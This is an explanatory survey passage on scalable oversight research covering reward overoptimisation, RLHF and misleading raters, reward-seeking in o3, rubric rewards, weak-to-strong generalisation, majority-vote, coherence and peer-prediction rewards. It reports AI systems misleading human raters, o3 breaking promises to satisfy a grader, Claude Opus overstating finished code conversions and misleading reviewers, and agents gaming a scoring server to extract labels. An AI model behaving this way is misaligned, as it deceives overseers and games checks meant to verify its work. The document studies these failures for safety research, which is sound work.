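Finding the point at which more training starts to do harm would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human raters. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, then optimised a language model against these proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the true score throughout. It rose, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

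They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original. One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning. The gold score $R$, counted from zero at the start, followed a different curve for each:

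$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at $d = 2$, or choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would lose a third of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

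Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. When the proxy's score rises by one point, the true score rises on average by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. The real share can be small but never negative, so noise of this kind would slow improvement without reversing it. The proxies must have made errors of another kind, perhaps because optimisation produced answers unlike any in their training data.

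Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, with GPT-4's preferences serving as the truth. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the number of comparisons affects the result.

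The original experiment used the gold model's scores as the truth, so its curves show how a reward model's scores diverge from those of the rater it imitates. They don't measure the rater's own errors. If the gold model had given high scores to confidently stated errors, an increase in them would have counted as progress.

### Answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues tested human raters on questions with known answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

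For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. They used a larger set of tests to determine whether the programs were correct.

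| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. With the specific reward, the raters judged answers less accurately than chance. They tried just as hard as before, using the full three minutes both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and could pass all the raters' own tests even when they were wrong. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became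 more accurate and misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious faults in this setup. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The model being trained was given such a short piece of the passage that it lacked the information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

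They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, this time giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short.

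The original results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which raters and models can usually see the relevant material. They may be better evidence about inaccessible targets. A reward model that can't see the passage, much like a rater who can't see what Alice is thinking, can reward only what sounds right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has had this effect in deployed systems. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how large the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

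### When the grader and the user want different things

A model that tries to do what its user wants and a model that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. So ordinary tests can't distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs change its behaviour.

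Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy learned the opposite. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each used the style it associated with the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but not how an AI behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

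Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, so they knew what the right result was. The method usually identified the correct party. One exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tasks.

They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tasks, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

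In another test, the documents created a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
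| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a bigger effect and almost stopped the promise-breaking. This is also worrying, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on expecting a reward for it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

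Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. It widened the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

The graders in these documents were automated, but the lesson applies to human raters too. A model that has learned to predict its grader's judgments behaves well only while the grader rewards good behaviour and the model predicts that it will be graded. These results come from programming tasks and from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model would behave.

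### Overselling work that is hard to check

Complaints from users suggest that released models also favour the appearance of success. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, reported that they had finished and played down problems. This happened mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

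In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code so that it could run several operations at once and be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described the old functions as kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

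Having a second AI review the work helped, but the first model's account of what it had done often misled the reviewer. Runs in which the model cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more. If the same thing happens in training, a reward from a model judge will reinforce the cheating.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. The argument, set out in a curator's note in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, is that training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. Otherwise both get the same reward, and apparent success usually takes less effort. The argument is plausible, but Greenblatt's observations can't confirm it, because they come from one person's unusually demanding use and include no comparison with models trained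 differently. Some of the failures could also have happened because the models weren't capable of the task.

An employee of an AI company objected in the discussion that current models don't actively work out how training will score them, don't scheme against their developers and usually admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed about admitting mistakes but was unsure whether the first claim held for all models. Results from o3, published later, show that reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour, though the employee may still be right about released models.

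Other users reported similar trouble. The physicist Matthew Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted a plot's error band to make the curve look smooth. Another reader pointed out that some work becomes easier to check with time. People can judge a strategy memo much better six months later, when they know whether its predictions came true, so trainers could treat it like a forecast.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year on tasks like those described, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. Companies have since released several newer models. Greenblatt expected the problems to last longest on work where experts disagree and neither a quick check nor a later event shows who is right.

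### Breaking approval into criteria

One way to improve the signal is to replace a general impression with a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini judged the model's responses against them. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

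$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights from the experiments, to two hypothetical responses.

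| Criterion | Weight | Explains the formula and recommends all 780 | Recommends 150 without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then lowers the dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
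| Recognises severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.19** |

The response with the dangerous dose gets twice the reward of the one with the right dose. A full answer that met every criterion would score higher than both, but until the model produces one, training could push it toward the dangerous one. Gunjal and colleagues found that such fixed sums can be brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

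They compared this with asking the judge for a score without a rubric. The rubric improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so an improvement from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. In another experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

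| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer, which raised the score by nearly 8 points even without a rubric. Turning that answer into a rubric added about 4 more. Rubrics therefore seem to work best when someone already knows a good answer.

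The two benchmarks also differ in their source of ground truth. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4o mini, which had also provided the rewards, decided whether a response met them. Some of the HealthBench gain may therefore come from learning what GPT-4o mini accepts. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more convincing evidence that the model learned something beyond that.

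Rubrics can also help where a verifier exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even if the final answer is correct.

### Updating the reward from written feedback

A fixed rubric can become a poor guide as training changes the model's answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, keep updating the reward with an expert's written comments. One version of their method works as follows:

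1. The expert writes a detailed assessment of some of the model's outputs and gives each a score.
2. A strong model turns a few of these assessments into a rubric for a weaker model, which serves as the proxy.
3. The model trains against the proxy for 50 steps, and the expert then scores about 100 new outputs.
4. If the expert's scores have not clearly fallen, training continues. If they have, it stops and the process returns to the first step.

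Ye and Benton found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse, so stopping in time matters. In another version, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's full assessments. These proxies were robust enough that they could update them at fixed intervals, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores. It also shows how many times fewer expert assessments each method needed.

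| Reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without feedback, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated rubrics | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, fewer assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned proxy, more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | – |

Rubrics helped the proxy with the stories but made no difference with the research plans. A proxy trained only on the expert's numbers led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update, while one that learned from the written comments without the numbers did as well as one that had both.

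Ye and Benton also give a rough test of whether a proxy is still useful. If $A_{\text{pr}}$ is an answer's advantage under the proxy and $R_{\text{exp}}$ its score from the expert, one small training step of size η changes the expert's average score by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, E[R_{\text{exp}} A_{\text{pr}}]$$

The step should help if the answers the proxy favours also tend to score higher with the expert. But this agreement weakened as training went on. The expert's scores sometimes fell even while the agreement was still positive, so someone has to keep checking with the expert.

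In these experiments the expert was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the research plans. A result of 100% means that Opus rated the outputs as highly as if it had graded all of the training itself, not that readers would enjoy the stories or that the planned experiments would work. Ye and Benton designed the method for tasks that experts judge well but have too little time to judge in full. On a hard-to-supervise task, where the experts share a mistake, the method would teach the model that mistake with fewer assessments.

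## Can easier labels or consistency replace missing answers?

When nobody can label the questions that matter, developers can train a model on easier questions, or on labels from a weaker judge, and rely on what it learns transferring to the hard questions. They can also reward the model for giving answers that agree with one another. Both methods can work surprisingly well, mainly because a large language model has already learned a great deal that its ordinary answers don't show. But neither method specifically targets the truth, and both can fail unnoticed when another feature of the data is more prominent.

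### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well models answer hard questions after training only on easy ones. They measured success by the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three terms are scores on hard questions. One is the score without training, one is the score after training on easy questions, and one is the score after training on hard questions. If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, then training on easy questions recovers 8 points of the 10-point gap, or 80%.

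The figure was between 70% and 100% in most of the experiments. The questions covered school science, college science, trivia and math word problems. Hase and colleagues sorted them by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. In one comparison, the easy word problems took two or three steps and the hard ones took six to eleven.

Some of this "training" was just eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. A model can't learn college science from ten questions for eight-year-olds, so it must already have had most of the ability. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, for hard questions as well as easy ones.

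Easy questions can even be better training data, because their labels are cheaper and more often right. On some specialised physics problems, people with or studying for a doctorate get up to 40% wrong. But transfer may weaken as the gap in difficulty grows, much as skill at short-range forecasting does not always extend to long-range forecasting. The hard questions in these experiments also needed known answers so that the models could be scored, so the results show transfer only from easy accessible questions to harder accessible ones.

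### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know far more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem that researchers can already test. A small model stands in for the human and labels questions, making some mistakes. Researchers then train a larger model on these labels and check whether it becomes more accurate than the small model.

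Imperfect labels can replace missing answers if the larger model, called the student, already represents the right distinction, since mostly correct labels may be enough to bring it out. Scattered mistakes do little harm, but the student can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors. These limits depend heavily on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher, the model supplying the labels, is, and a student that trains too long starts to fit the teacher's mistakes.

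The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, its student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

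A positive PGR does not show that the weak labels helped. If the strong model in this example would have scored 75% with no training at all, training on the weak labels lowered its score by 5 points, to 70%, but the PGR is still 0.5. Hase and colleagues use the untrained strong model as their baseline for this reason. Applying their formula to weak labels instead of easy ones would give (70 − 75) / (80 − 75), or −1.

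The ceiling also requires correct labels, and so does the test that produces the other two scores. PGR can therefore compare training methods on questions with known answers, but nobody can calculate it for an inaccessible target. Anyone who uses the method with the highest PGR on such a target has to assume that the method transfers.

### When AI agents optimised the measure

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods transfer after a long search for a high PGR. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing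 findings. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

The researchers then applied the agents' methods to new tasks, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions but only 0.47 on judging code, according to figures quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The code score was still twice the human baseline. Another method, which relied on the student's own untrained judgements, also worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those judgements were much worse.

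Transfer to a commercial model was weaker still. The researchers took a method that had reached 0.78 on the original task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences properly, because they had asked only for a single-letter choice between two replies.

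The score of 0.97 is also probably too high. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to calculate and return the PGR. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others discovered correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.

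None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching the system led the agents to find new ones. Ordinary checks missed some shortcuts. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data, such as the most frequent answer to a mathematical problem often being correct, also scored well on test questions from a different source.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority-vote rewards deliberately use the same pattern. The model answers a question several times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one, so nobody needs to know which answer is correct.

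A puzzle from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, shows the danger. The puzzle is how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 and back to where it started. The correct answer is 4. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but this misses the extra turn added by travelling around the large circle. A 1982 American college admission test included this problem, and the problem's setter got the answer wrong.

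Suppose a model answers 3 in 40% of its attempts, 4 in 35% and something else in the rest. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how majority voting changes these shares. Let $p$ be the share of the most common answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new share would be

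$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, the shares change as follows:

| Round | Answers 3 (wrong) | Answers 4 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If 4 had been the most common answer, the same arithmetic would have raised its share from 40% to 93%. He and colleagues call this process sharpening, because it amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. Each step of real training makes only part of this shift, but they prove that the model still ends up always giving its original majority answer, provided that the majority answer doesn't change during training.

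Sharpening can still make a model more accurate. Suppose a model is right in 60% of attempts on 70 of 100 questions, and its majority answer to each of these is correct. On the other 30, it is right in 20% of attempts and its majority answer is wrong. Its average accuracy is 48%. After complete sharpening, it always gives its majority answer, so its accuracy rises to 70%. A person could get the same 70% without any training by taking a majority vote over the original model's answers.

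He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematical problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the settings and tried four other rewards based on the model's confidence. Nearly every run eventually deteriorated. The most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

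The proof doesn't explain this fall, because it assumes that the majority answers never change. Under that assumption, accuracy in the example above would settle at 70%. But in the runs that collapsed, almost none of the rewards matched the ones that correct answers would have earned, so the majority must have switched to wrong answers on many questions. A model can always get the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is correct.

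The other rewards failed in different ways. A reward for the probability of the whole answer favoured very short answers, because every additional word lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

The time before collapse depended heavily on the starting model. A Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps and a Qwen base model within 200, while a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions remained stable throughout.

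Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. They also trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on two mathematics competitions. Correct answers to the training problems can't explain that gain, so training must have strengthened the model's existing preferences on other problems, where its preferred answers were right more often.

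Training had more lasting success when the model could check its own answers. In a number puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether its expression did so. Checking an expression is easier than finding one that works. The model's judgements became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, while its true success rate kept rising.

### Labels that predict one another

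Majority voting compares answers to a single question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a set of labels that fit together across many questions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each claim $x_i$ a label $y_i$, such as "true" or "false". It scores the whole set of labels $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

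The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model gives each label a high probability based on all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked "true", and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the contradiction count, labelling everything "true" could get a high score, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

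Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions this causes, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and does so more strictly as the search goes on.

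The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. This worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions. It worked better than fine-tuning on labels from individual human annotators for judging which chat reply is more helpful and harmless. The model also learned to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, and was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

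*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. Many labelling rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner needs a reason to prefer one. Coherence favours rules that are simple for the pretrained model, which learned what is simple from an enormous amount of human writing. Concepts that people often use, such as correctness, therefore have an advantage.

The same explanation predicts where the method should fail. Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can find a concept that is already natural to the model, but it can't discover which concept the trainer has in mind.

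### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction can sometimes identify a correct answer even when it is in the minority. Suppose one model answers 4 to the circle puzzle and predicts that a second model will answer 3, the common mistake. The second model answers 3 and predicts that the first will too. Only the first model's prediction is correct, so the method ranks that model higher, and nobody has to understand the geometry. As Qiu and colleagues explain, someone with more information can work out what a less informed person will say, but the reverse is much harder.

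This simple version is easy to cheat. A model could predict the other honestly and answer at random itself, which would make it impossible to predict. Qiu and colleagues therefore use a third model, called the expert, which estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ the answer to predict, the score is

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

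If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 20% to 50%, the score is log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is −0.69. Random answers don't help the expert predict $A_t$, so they score zero on average.

A participant cannot gain by being the only one to lie if the participants and the expert start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, and the expert reports its probabilities honestly. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied enough group can approximately replace the shared beliefs. But neither result covers participants who lie together. If all the participants swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well, and everyone would get the same score as if they had been honest.

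In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly worked less well.

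Weak experts were often the best. A weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and an honest answer makes a bigger difference. In one comparison, scores from an expert with half a billion parameters correlated with correctness at 0.19, while those from an expert with 7 billion correlated at −0.16. Developers can choose a good expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but this still requires some ground truth.

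The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four participants and one 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half of the participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher in some of these cases.

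### How a falsehood can be coherent

All these methods reward some kind of agreement, but false answers can also agree with one another. Suppose Alice dislikes her new manager but always speaks well of him. A model could label claims about her opinion of him according to what she thinks or what she would say, and both sets of labels could be consistent.

| Claim | What Alice thinks | What Alice would say |
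|---|---|---|
| She likes her manager. | False | True |
| She dislikes her manager. | True | False |
| She would choose to work with him again. | False | True |
| She hopes that he will leave. | True | False |

All four labels in the second column are wrong, but they pass every consistency check described here. Both columns give opposite labels to the first two claims, as logic requires. In both, someone who hopes the manager will leave would not choose to work with him again. Anyone who saw three labels in either column could guess the fourth. A model that always followed the second column would give the same answer on every attempt, and several such models would agree with one another.

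Adding more claims about Alice would not help, because each has an answer in both columns. What a typical person believes, or what the trainer would accept, also forms a coherent set of answers. Consistency checks can expose careless errors, but they give no basis for choosing between these sets.

### Three stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both transfer and consistency on data designed to cause such failures, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods prompted the model with examples it had labelled itself. Others used a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), for example, looks for a probe that gives confident, opposite scores to a claim and its negation. To test transfer,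 the researchers trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

In their first test, the researchers added features that might stand out more than truth. Each math problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers altered the prompt or one solution at random.

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor endorses one of the answers | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
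| One solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The professor was as likely to be wrong as right, so the endorsement carried no information. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but every method except some combinations of probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

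The second test used unbalanced training sets, because someone looking for malicious code will usually have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, only the probe trained on comparing numbers exceeded 0.75. That probe did not use the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

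Imbalance did not always hurt the probes' performance. On mathematical solutions, probes such as CCS got worse when every training example was correct, but did at least as well as before when every example was incorrect. The researchers had not expected this.

The third test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions scores near the middle. If $G$ stands for the mathematical scores and $X$ for an equal mixture of both kinds, the measure of relative confidence is

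$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

If both kinds of score have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If they have the same average but the opinions vary only a tenth as much, the result is 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones well. A user could not have told from the scores which questions had answers.

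Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies: training a probe on consistency and easy labels together, and combining many probes. Both sometimes helped, and combined probes were the exception on the political statements, but neither was reliable across the tests.

The study leaves some room for optimism because it did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and its mixture of mathematics and politics was artificial. But the scoring gave the fully unsupervised probes an advantage. Such a probe can separate true claims from false ones without showing which side is true, so the researchers used correct labels to choose the side that gave the better score. On a real task without those labels, a method that had learned political leaning could look as successful as one that had learned truth.

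### Labels that only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert knows the answer, but several can each rule out some possibilities. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial labels.

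Each question has $K$ possible answers and a specialist for each one. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $q$ the share of "no" cases in which the model avoids the excluded option. A correct model always avoids it. A wrong one picks it with probability 1/($K$ − 1), because each wrong option is equally likely to be the excluded one. Therefore

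$$1 - q = \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Partial labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so the estimate needs more of them. Matching the precision of $n$ ordinary labels takes $n(1 + (K-2)/A)$ partial ones. With four options and 70% accuracy, 386 partial labels give the same precision as 100 ordinary ones. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 7,100.

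The experiments showed the same pattern. On medical abstracts in a few disease categories, partial labels gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8% and ordinary labels 70.4%, with standard errors of about one point. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.7 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, partial labels gave an estimate of 10.8% with an error of 16 points, too imprecise to be useful. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of combining AI models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

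The researchers generated the partial labels from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the results don't include human mistakes or overlapping fields. The formula also depends on choosing specialists at random. If only cardiologists were available, a model that never diagnosed heart disease would never pick an excluded option, and the formula would give it an accuracy of 100%.

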